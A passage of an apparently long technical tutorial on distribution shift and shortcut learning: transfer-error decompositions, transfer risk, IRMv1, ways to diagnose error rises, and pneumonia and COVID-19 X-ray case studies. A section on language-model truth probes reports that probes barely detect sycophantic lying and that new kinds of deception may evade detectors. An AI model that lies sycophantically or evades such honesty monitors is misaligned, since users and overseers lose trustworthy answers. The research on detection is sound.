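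When both inputs are kept, the refitted predictor still uses the laboratory reading, but with the opposite sign. A low error after refitting shows that the features contain useful information about the outcome, but it doesn't show that they are causal.

### Four parts of the transfer error

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide transfer error further. They keep the features frozen and compute four errors:

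- $e'_0$ is the error of the original final predictor in the training environments.
- $e'_1$ is the lowest error in the test environments that any final predictor of the same type can reach.
- $e'_2$ is the error in the test environments of a final predictor fitted to the training and test environments together.
- $e'_3$ is the error of the original final predictor in the test environments, which is the transfer error.

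The transfer error is the sum of $e'_0$ and the differences between these errors. The table shows this calculation for the three-variable example, with squared error and the two hospitals weighted equally.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Features $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Feature $X_1+X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | $e'_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test set inseparability | $e'_1 - e'_0$ | 0 | 1 |
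| Training-test misalignment | $e'_2 - e'_1$ | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Classifier non-invariance | $e'_3 - e'_2$ | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| Transfer error | $e'_3$ | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Inseparability is the extra error that remains even with the best final predictor for the new environment. Misalignment is the error added by using one final predictor for both the old and new environments. Non-invariance is the error that a better final predictor for both environments could have avoided.

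Inseparability also depends on how hard the new environment is. At a hospital with $s=4$ and $c=1$, the refitted error with both inputs is 0.8, so inseparability is 0.3 even though the features have lost no information. Comparing $e'_1$ with the error of a network trained entirely in the test environment corrects for this. Galstyan and colleagues assume that outcomes are equally frequent in every environment, and note that a part can be negative if the test environment is easier.

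One experiment applied the method to coloured digits, with a new random colour for each digit in each environment. Most training methods, including ERM, had error rates above 80% in a new environment. Inseparability was close to zero, so a refitted linear predictor could tell the digits apart. But the features may have represented only colour, because colour alone identifies the digit within any one environment. The exception to these high error rates was a method that penalises information about the environment in the features. At the right penalty strength, it had an error rate of 9% in both the training and test environments.

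The results were different for tumour detection on the tissue slides in *WILDS*. Among networks that did well, the largest part of the error at a hospital left out of training was inseparability, which a better final predictor would not have removed. Inseparability also varied greatly between random seeds.

Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet pictures and trained only a linear predictor on its features. In the best version, the error rates at two unseen hospitals were 9.7% and 7.0%, compared with 16.4% and 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. Freezing may not explain the lower error rates, because the two networks also differed in pretraining and architecture. When Yu and colleagues compared full training with last-layer training from the same pretrained network, either could perform better.

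The slides also illustrate how a poor refit makes the features look worse than they are. A final predictor fitted with labels from the unseen hospitals had estimated errors of 12.3% and 6.2%. The first figure was supposed to be a lower bound, but it is higher than the 9.7% achieved without those labels. Galstyan and colleagues acknowledge that their fitting procedure can miss the best final predictor, so it is worth trying several settings before attributing the error to the features.

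### Transfer risk

Refitting in the new environment can hide a reversed shortcut, as it did with the laboratory reading. Transfer risk, which Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations That Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, introduced as a score for feature maps, instead tests each fitted predictor in environments it was not fitted to. Let $\Omega$ be the set of training environments and $\Phi$ the feature map. For each environment $Q$, fit the best final predictor on the features, $w(Q;\Phi)$. Then find the mixture of the other environments on which it does worst, and add up these worst losses:

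$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi;\Omega) = \sum_{Q\in\Omega}\ \sup_{P\in\mathrm{Conv}(\Omega\setminus Q)} \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ell(w(Q;\Phi)\circ\Phi)\right], \qquad w(Q;\Phi)=\arg\min_w \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(w\circ\Phi)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{Conv}(\Omega\setminus Q)$ is the set of all mixtures of the environments other than $Q$. A mixture might take 30% of its cases from one hospital and 70% from another.

No mixture of environments has a higher expected loss than the worst environment in it, because the mixture's loss is a weighted average of the losses on its components. If the losses at two hospitals are 0.4 and 0.9, no mixture of the two has a loss above 0.9. This makes transfer risk easy to compute from a transfer matrix in which every row uses the same frozen features. It is the sum of each row's largest off-diagonal loss.

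One noisy environment can dominate this sum. Xu and Jaakkola mention a version that adds up the losses in all the other environments instead of using only the worst one, and say it can be more resistant to outliers.

Invariant Risk Minimization requires one final predictor to be optimal in every training environment. Under transfer risk, the best predictor can differ between environments, but the difference matters only if it raises the loss. The table compares two pairs of hospitals from the three-variable example, with $s=1$ and squared error.

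| Features | Same final predictor optimal at both? | Transfer risk, $c=1$ and $c=1.1$ | Transfer risk, $c=1$ and $c=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | yes | 2 | 2 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | no | 0.96 | 7 |
| A constant | yes | 4 | 4 |

When the laboratory equipment differs slightly, the best weights differ too, so the invariance requirement rules out using both inputs. Transfer risk is still lower with both, because either hospital's predictor works well at the other. When the reading reverses, transfer risk is lower with $X_1$ alone. Constant features have zero transfer excess but high transfer risk in both cases, because transfer risk includes the whole loss. But a stable shortcut lowers transfer risk, just as it lowers transfer error.

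Xu and Jaakkola also train networks to have low transfer risk, which they call transfer risk minimisation. At each step they pick an environment $Q$, fit a final predictor there, give more weight to the other environments where it does badly, and adjust the features. They shift the weights gradually because training is more stable that way than when it jumps to the worst environment. Changing the features affects the loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ in the other environments both directly and through the final predictor, which must be refitted in $Q$:

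$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_P}{d\Phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_P}{\partial \Phi} + \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_P}{\partial w}\right)^{\top}\frac{dw}{d\Phi}$$

Computing the second term exactly takes a lot of compute, so the method approximates it. For actual predictions, the method trains one more final predictor on all the training environments.

### Low penalty, high transfer risk

Invariant Risk Minimization is hard to carry out exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version called IRMv1. It minimises

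$$\sum_e \left( R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\left\lVert\nabla_w R^e(w\circ\Phi)\right\rVert^2 \right)$$

The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is the squared slope of the risk with respect to the final predictor $w$. It is zero in an environment where no small change to $w$ would lower the risk.

Xu and Jaakkola prove that a classifier can nearly minimise this objective and still have high transfer risk. They use Rosenfeld and colleagues' (2020) model of the data, in which the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The values of the stable features cluster around one centre when the outcome is +1 and around the opposite point when it is −1, and these centres are the same in every environment. The spurious features cluster in the same way, but their centres differ between environments.

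The proof constructs a feature map that always passes on the stable features. It replaces the spurious features with zeros when they fall near the centres of any training environment except one, hospital A, and otherwise passes them on unchanged. With many spurious features, nearly all cases at the other training hospitals fall near their own hospital's centres, so the final predictor almost never receives the spurious features there and the penalty is tiny. It does receive them at hospital A, but the proof uses the final predictor that is optimal for A, so the penalty there is zero.

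The transfer risk is high because the spurious features have the opposite relation to the outcome at a hospital B. The feature map passes these features on only in rare cases at B, and the best final predictor for B gives them weights suited to those cases. At hospital A the map passes them on nearly all the time, and the average loss of B's predictor is at least about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the loss from assigning each outcome a probability of one half. The classifier also fails in new environments whose centres are far from those in training. The feature map does not remove the spurious features there, so on most cases the classifier behaves like one trained by ERM.

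The theorem shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that training would find it. It also assumes that one can fit B's final predictor exactly. With 100 spurious features, the bound in the proof implies that they reach the final predictor in fewer than four cases in a million at B. An ordinary sample would probably contain no such cases, so the data wouldn't determine B's weights on those features, and an estimate of transfer risk could miss the problem too.

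In Xu and Jaakkola's experiments, networks trained with IRMv1 had low IRMv1 loss but much higher transfer risk than networks trained to minimise transfer risk. The table gives accuracies in new environments. In the coloured digits dataset, each of the ten digits has its own colour in all or most training images, while the test images have random colours. PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches.

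| Training method | Coloured digits | PACS, tested on art | PACS, average over four held-out styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 57% | 73% | 74.1% |
| ERM | 57% | 74% | 74.1% |
| Transfer risk minimisation | 78% | 81% | 77.5% |

Transfer risk minimisation's largest gain over ERM was 7 points, on art, but on photographs it did about a point worse (93.7% against 94.8%). Its average lead over the next-best method, MLDG, was 1.1 points, which fell to 0.2 with a larger network (82.9% against 82.7%). Without the second term of the gradient, its average was still 76.9%, so the direct term produced most of the gain over ERM.

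These are Xu and Jaakkola's own results from 2021, and nobody seems to have replicated them independently. The training set-up can matter more than the method. On PACS in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for Invariant Risk Minimization, both higher than any average that Xu and Jaakkola report for transfer risk minimisation. Only a comparison under the same conditions could show whether transfer risk minimisation keeps its advantage.

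### Truth probes in language models

Researchers run nearly the same test on language models. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that is trained to predict some property of the text from the activations while the language model stays fixed. The activations are the features, and the probe is the final predictor. Researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on another to see whether the relation between the activations and the property also holds on the second.

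Many of these studies use true and false statements, partly because a general truth probe might detect when a model produces something false. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported linear probes that transferred between datasets, including to negated statements. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one question-answering dataset failed to generalise to others.

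Good transfer is impressive only if the answer can't be predicted from the wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on words and letter sequences, without a language model, and compared them with Marks and Tegmark's published probes for two sizes of Llama 2. Half the statements in each dataset are true, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
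|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes use something other than wording. The last row shows how misleading a test within one dataset can be. Predicting from wording alone gives 99% accuracy on held-out "larger than" statements, presumably because a statement that starts with a big number is usually true. The same cue is always wrong for "smaller than", and the smaller model's probe is wrong almost as often.

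An accuracy or ranking far below chance suggests that the problem is in the final predictor rather than the features. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured probes at each layer by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onward. On negated facts, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Reversing the sign of these probes would make them nearly perfect on negated facts, so the activations must contain the information needed to separate true statements from false ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on negated facts without being reversed, which is why a failure at one layer is weak evidence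 about the model as a whole.

Two recent studies computed larger transfer matrices and reached different conclusions. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could predict if a model's answer to a question was correct. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and seven tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. They compared each transferred probe with one trained on the target task. Probes transferred between three tasks that mainly require recalling facts, but for most other pairs of tasks, the transferred probe did substantially worse than the one trained on the target task. Training a probe on the other six tasks together did not solve the problem.

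*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) used ten datasets and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Five of the datasets each covered one kind of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They also scored about 0.55 when the user had asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement counted as the lie. On those labels, a probe for literal truth would score near 0 and a probe for honesty as the labels define it would score near 1, so 0.55 fits neither. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best single-dataset probe.

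The two studies disagree less than it seems. Ying and colleagues trained their pooled probe on examples of every kind of case they tested it on, while Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training. When Azizian and colleagues included it, their pooled probe was only slightly worse than the target-trained one. Both results suggest that one linear probe can work on many known tasks, but neither shows that it will work on a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

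The training data may also matter. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained and tested probes on every combination of three datasets. Probes trained on word definitions transferred better than those trained on city locations, which the paper attributes to the definitions' wider range of topics.

### Interpreting a probe that does not transfer

A probe that fails on a new dataset is not a general detector of truth, but the language model may still represent truth in a general way. Many different probes can fit the training dataset almost equally well, and training may have picked one that relies on something specific to that dataset.

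The errors that Galstyan and colleagues describe help narrow down why a predictor fails. In Ying and colleagues' study, probes trained on the target dataset had an AUROC above 0.95 and the pooled probe did well, but the transferred probe for sycophantic lying was near chance. The activations contained the information, and a single final predictor could work on all the datasets, so the fault was mainly in the transferred probe. If a target-trained probe also fails, the information may be missing from those activations, although it could still be present at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't use.

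A pooled probe can succeed even if the model has no single, general representation of truth. A linear probe can add together several directions in the activations, each useful for one task, as long as they don't interfere. Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. They take this as evidence that the tasks use nearly orthogonal directions, so that moving along one has almost no effect on the others.

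Comparing the directions themselves can mislead, because activations hardly vary along most of the thousands of available dimensions. Two probes may differ greatly along those dimensions and still make almost the same predictions. The ordinary cosine similarity between probes, which treats all dimensions equally, explained 56% of the variation in AUROC between Ying and colleagues' pairs of datasets. They also used a version that accounts for how much the test activations vary:

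$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation. Azizian and colleagues' evidence that the directions are orthogonal is based partly on the ordinary cosine, so it may understate how similar their probes are in practice.

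A lower probe score can also mean that the new data contain less information about the target. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, then probed them for the studies' total precision. Under a shift in the data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest $R^2$ achievable from the full data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the $R^2$ achievable from a simple part of the input rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score was 78% of the way from the simple-input score to the highest achievable score before the shift and 82% after it, so the network's features had not become less informative relative to what was available. This is the same calculation as completeness, with a simple predictor as the baseline.

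A probe that transfers well may still detect information that the model does not use when it answers questions. Ying and colleagues tested this by shifting the activations of a smaller Llama model along different truth directions while it assessed right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of right answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which was the best at detecting falsehoods across datasets, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the specific directions probably had an advantage on factual questions because many of them came from factual datasets.

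## Finding the cause of a rise in error

When a predictor makes more errors in a new environment, a shortcut is only one possible reason. The inputs may be unfamiliar, the outcomes may be more or less common, the labels may be noisier or defined differently, or the training set may have been too small. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause before retraining.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
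|---|---|---|
| Different outcome frequencies | Reweight the new cases to the training frequencies | The error falls back towards its in-distribution level |
| Different label definition | Have the same people relabel a sample from both environments by one rule | The gap shrinks |
| Noisier labels | Have two people label the same cases independently in each environment | They disagree more often in the new one |
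| Too little training data | Retrain on a quarter, a half and all of the training cases | The transfer error is still falling steeply at full size |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Compare new cases that resemble the training data with those that don't | The extra errors are mostly in cases unlike the training data |
| Reliance on a spurious feature | Change the suspected feature and leave everything else alone | The gap shrinks |

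The frequency check comes first because it needs no new data. In the earlier bobcat example, reweighting the pictures from the site with more bobcats lowers the error rate from 12.5% to the original 6.5%, so the difference in frequencies explains the whole rise.

Label noise can double a predictor's measured error rate without making its predictions any less accurate. Suppose a two-class classifier is truly wrong in 8% of cases, and the new environment's records contain the wrong label for a random 10%. The measured error is then 16.4%. This noise widens the transfer gap but has little effect on the transfer excess. If the new environment defines the label differently, the excess is large, because a local predictor learns the new definition while the imported predictor still uses the old one.

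More training cases from the same hospital usually won't stop a predictor from relying on a shortcut, because the shortcut works for those cases too. Errors caused by unfamiliar inputs are harder to tell apart from errors caused by a shortcut, since a new scanner may both produce strange-looking images and leave out a mark that the predictor used. The most useful cases for separating the two look familiar but combine a feature with the other outcome, such as a healthy patient's X-ray with a mark that used to go with disease. Several causes can operate together, so it helps to record how much of the gap in error each check removes.

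### Dividing the rise between inputs and outcomes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a formal way to divide a rise in error between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation of outcomes to inputs. Let $P$ be the training environment and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the predictor's average loss in each on cases with inputs $x$. If $R_Q(x)$ is higher than $R_P(x)$, the relation has changed in a way that raises the predictor's error.

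This comparison is possible only for inputs that occur in both environments. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here $p$, $q$ and $s$ are the densities of the inputs under $P$, $Q$ and $S$. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs, } P \text{ to } S} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{relation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs, } S \text{ to } Q}$$

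The first term is large if the new environment has more of the cases that were hard in training. The middle term measures the effect of changing only the relation between inputs and outcomes, with the inputs held fixed. The last term is large if the predictor does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose a classifier was trained at hospital A and tested at hospital B, and age group is the only input that matters:

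| Age | Share at A | Share at B | Share in $S$ | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| 40 to 64 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 50% | 0% | none to measure | 30% |

The overall error is 7.5% at A and 22.5% at B. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of cases from both hospitals and train a second classifier to predict, from the inputs, which hospital a case came from. Here the probability of hospital B is 0.25 for patients under 40, 0.5 for those aged 40 to 64, and 1 for older ones.
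2. Weight each case from A by its probability of coming from B, and each case from B by its probability of coming from A. Both weighted samples then have the age mix of $S$.
3. Compute the weighted errors. They are $0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 15\% = 9\%$ for the cases from A and $0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 14\%$ for those from B.
4. Subtract each error from the next in the sequence 7.5%, 9%, 14%, 22.5%.

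The rise of 15 points therefore consists of 1.5 points from a harder mix of familiar patients, 5 from a changed relation, and 8.5 from the older patients whom hospital A never saw. If the pool is unequal, with a fraction $\alpha$ of its cases from $Q$, and $\pi$ is a case's estimated probability of coming from $Q$, the weights become

$$w_P = \frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}, \qquad w_Q = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

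Cai and colleagues tested the method on American census data, where they had arranged the change themselves and so knew what it was. The task was to predict whether a person has a job, and the table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The standard errors, computed with the bootstrap as they recommend, are all below one point.

| Training data | New data | Inputs, $P$ to $S$ | Relation | Inputs, $S$ to $Q$ |
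|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education omitted | Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The results suggested a different remedy in each case. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. Where the training data had only young people, a new model trained on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Where the training data had some older people but too many young ones, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The last term was the largest in that case too, so a large last term doesn't always mean that new data is needed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

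The middle term doesn't identify a cause either. In the Maryland test it was large because education affects employment, people in Maryland have more education, and education wasn't among the predictor's inputs. A shortcut can appear in any of the terms, depending on what is used as the input. Any summary of a case can replace the original inputs, such as a suspected feature or the features a network has learned. Using the outcome itself as the summary measures the effect of changed outcome frequencies.

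A test on satellite images by Cai and colleagues shows why the choice matters. They compared ERM with DANN, which trains a network's features to look alike in both environments. With those features as the summary, ERM lost 7.4 points in the new environment, all from shifts in the features. Although DANN had made the features look similar, it still lost 7.0 points, 5.3 of them because the relation between the features and land use changed.

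The decomposition is invalid if the environments share no inputs, and unreliable if they share few. Suppose 99% of hospital A's patients are under 40, 99% of hospital B's are 65 or over, and the remaining 1% at each are in between. The shared distribution then contains only the middle group, about ten patients per hospital if each tests 1,000. If the predictor gets one of the ten wrong at A and three at B, the relation term is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17. If B diagnoses its older patients by a different rule, the effect of that rule is counted in the last term, because A has no such patients to compare them with.

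Medical images from different hospitals often lack this overlap, since a network can tell from almost any X-ray which hospital took it. Using a coarser summary, such as age and sex, restores the overlap but may leave out the difference that raised the error. The method also compares only two environments at a time and needs a loss that averages over individual cases, which rules out AUROC, the usual score in medical imaging.

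### Changing a suspected feature

Shuffling is usually the easiest way to test whether a particular feature caused the rise in error. It involves randomly reassigning the feature's values among the test cases and measuring the error again. In the three-variable example, the predictor $X_1/2 + X_2/2$ has an error of 0.5 in training and 3.5 after the reversal. When the laboratory reading is shuffled within each hospital, the error is 2 at both. The gap disappears, so the reading accounts for all of it.

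Shuffling the cause, $X_1$, gives errors of 1 and 5, so the gap remains, but the error at the training hospital doubles. A rise in error after shuffling in one environment therefore shows only that the predictor uses the feature, which may be a cause or a shortcut. Shuffling can also create combinations that never occur, such as a child's age with an elderly patient's X-ray, and the predictor may fail on those because they are unfamiliar.

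One can instead balance the training data by removing or reweighting cases until the suspected feature is equally common with each outcome, then retrain the predictor and repeat the transfer test. In the marked X-ray example, the mark predicted the disease correctly for 90% of patients at hospital A. Of 1,000 X-rays there, only 50 are marked and show healthy patients, and 50 are unmarked and show sick patients, so removing cases to balance the set leaves 50 of each of the four kinds, or 200 in all. A smaller training set raises the error by itself, so the right comparison is with a predictor trained on 200 of the original X-rays chosen at random.

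Matching compares sick and healthy test patients who have the same value of the suspected feature, and it requires no retraining. At hospital A, a predictor that uses only the mark has an AUROC of 0.9 overall. Among marked X-rays, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

### Mistakes in a second environment

Shuffling, balancing and matching all require a suspected feature. Bao, Chang and Barzilay showed in 2021 how to look for one using a classifier's mistakes, a result that *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) reviews. They train a classifier in one environment, apply it to a second, and separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. If the classifier has learned the true probabilities of each outcome in the first environment, this split reveals the unstable feature. The proof covers two outcomes and assumes that the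 feature is equally common in both environments once the outcomes are weighted equally.

The coloured digits, whose shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both training environments, help to show why this works. Suppose a classifier learns the exact probabilities in the first environment and makes each guess by drawing a label at random with those probabilities. Its mistakes then look like this:

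| Environment | Share of cases wrong | Shape agrees with label among mistakes | Colour agrees with label among mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (colour agrees 90%) | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Second (colour agrees 80%) | 23% | 58% | 31% |

Among the classifier's mistakes in the first environment, neither feature is related to the label. In the second environment, the colour points to the wrong label in 69% of the mistakes, because the classifier gives the colour too much weight. An ordinary transfer test would show only that the error rose by 7 points.

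Bao and colleagues also use the split for training. In this example, if 30% of the mixture is correctly predicted examples and 70% is wrongly predicted ones, the colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, while the shape still agrees with it in 64% of cases. Nobody knows the right proportions in practice, so Bao and colleagues train a new classifier to minimise the worst error over all mixtures.

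Most classifiers report the most likely label instead of drawing one at random from their predicted probabilities. Here the most likely label always matches the colour, so in both environments the classifier is wrong exactly when the colour disagrees with the given label. These mistakes show which feature the classifier uses, but not whether that feature is unstable. Drawing labels at random avoids this problem if the predicted probabilities are accurate. Someone must still look through the mistakes to work out what the feature is, and wrongly labelled cases will accumulate among them too.

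### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Two medical studies from 2018 and 2020 show how researchers have combined such checks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, keeping each patient's images in a single part of the split. They used all the Indiana images for testing. These are the AUROCs:

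| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at one site did clearly worse on patients from the other site than on new patients from their own. Their scores on the Indiana images were not clearly lower, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a drop.

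The score of 0.931 is suspicious because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two sites. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so a network that recognises the site can rank most pairs of patients correctly without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only the site's pneumonia rate would score 0.861 on the pooled images. Scoring each site separately, which is a form of matching, removes this advantage.

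They then checked whether a network could tell which hospital an image came from. A network trained to do this was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. This showed that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it.

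Zech and colleagues got that evidence by experimenting on the training data. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each site. In each group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both sites pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
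| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled score rose as the site became more informative, in either direction, but the score in Indiana did not. This is strong evidence that the networks used the site. The evidence that using it made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). In the original comparison, the network trained on both sites had the highest Indiana score of the three.

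The experiment doesn't explain why networks trained at a single site did worse at the other, because a network can't learn to use differences between sites from one site's data. The networks may have learned shortcuts within their own site. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Differences in labelling could also have contributed, because at Mount Sinai an image was labelled positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate these explanations.

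### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 on X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what the networks had learned. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021).

The study used two datasets. The first resembled those in the published work, with 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific articles, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. The second dataset was meant to have fewer such differences. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images came from the same region of Spain, although from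 different hospitals and periods.

Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it and lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well at home and poorly on the first. DeGrave and colleagues then tested two other explanations for the gap:

- **Excessive flexibility.** They tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on fixed image features. The gap did not improve.
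- **Different label definitions.** Images from articles probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. They relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The gap remained.

These checks don't rule out unfamiliar inputs as a cause, because images cropped from articles look different from hospital files. The researchers needed direct evidence about the features. They couldn't balance the first dataset as Zech and colleagues had balanced theirs, because each source contained only one outcome.

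They began with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The researchers also trained other networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, the markers and the borders, and the COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. Because so many features changed at once, this result couldn't show how much any one of them mattered.

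Editing one feature at a time can show whether a predictor relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that label left and right between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative chest X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image by more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

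These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker can strongly affect a prediction, but not how often it does or how much of the gap it explains. Still, a medically irrelevant marker should have almost no effect, and unfamiliar inputs alone wouldn't explain why each marker moved the odds towards the class it had accompanied in training. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, which would also make balancing and matching possible.

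Later COVID-19 studies have included similar checks. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) trained networks on a British dataset and tested them on patients from Leeds and from a Spanish hospital. It also redefined the classes for some of the Leeds patients, and one version counted other kinds of pneumonia as positive. A COVID-19 detector that does better under that definition is probably responding to pneumonia in general.

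Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that had an AUROC of 0.76 on patient data collected at one institution up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022. They retrained the network on the second set, fine-tuned it there, penalised large weights to limit overfitting, and divided the first set into training and test patients in 200 different ways. Retraining supplies the reference for transfer excess, so a score near 0.67 after retraining would suggest that the second set was harder. The 200 divisions test whether the original 0.76 was partly due to a lucky split.

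## When a low transfer error hides a shortcut

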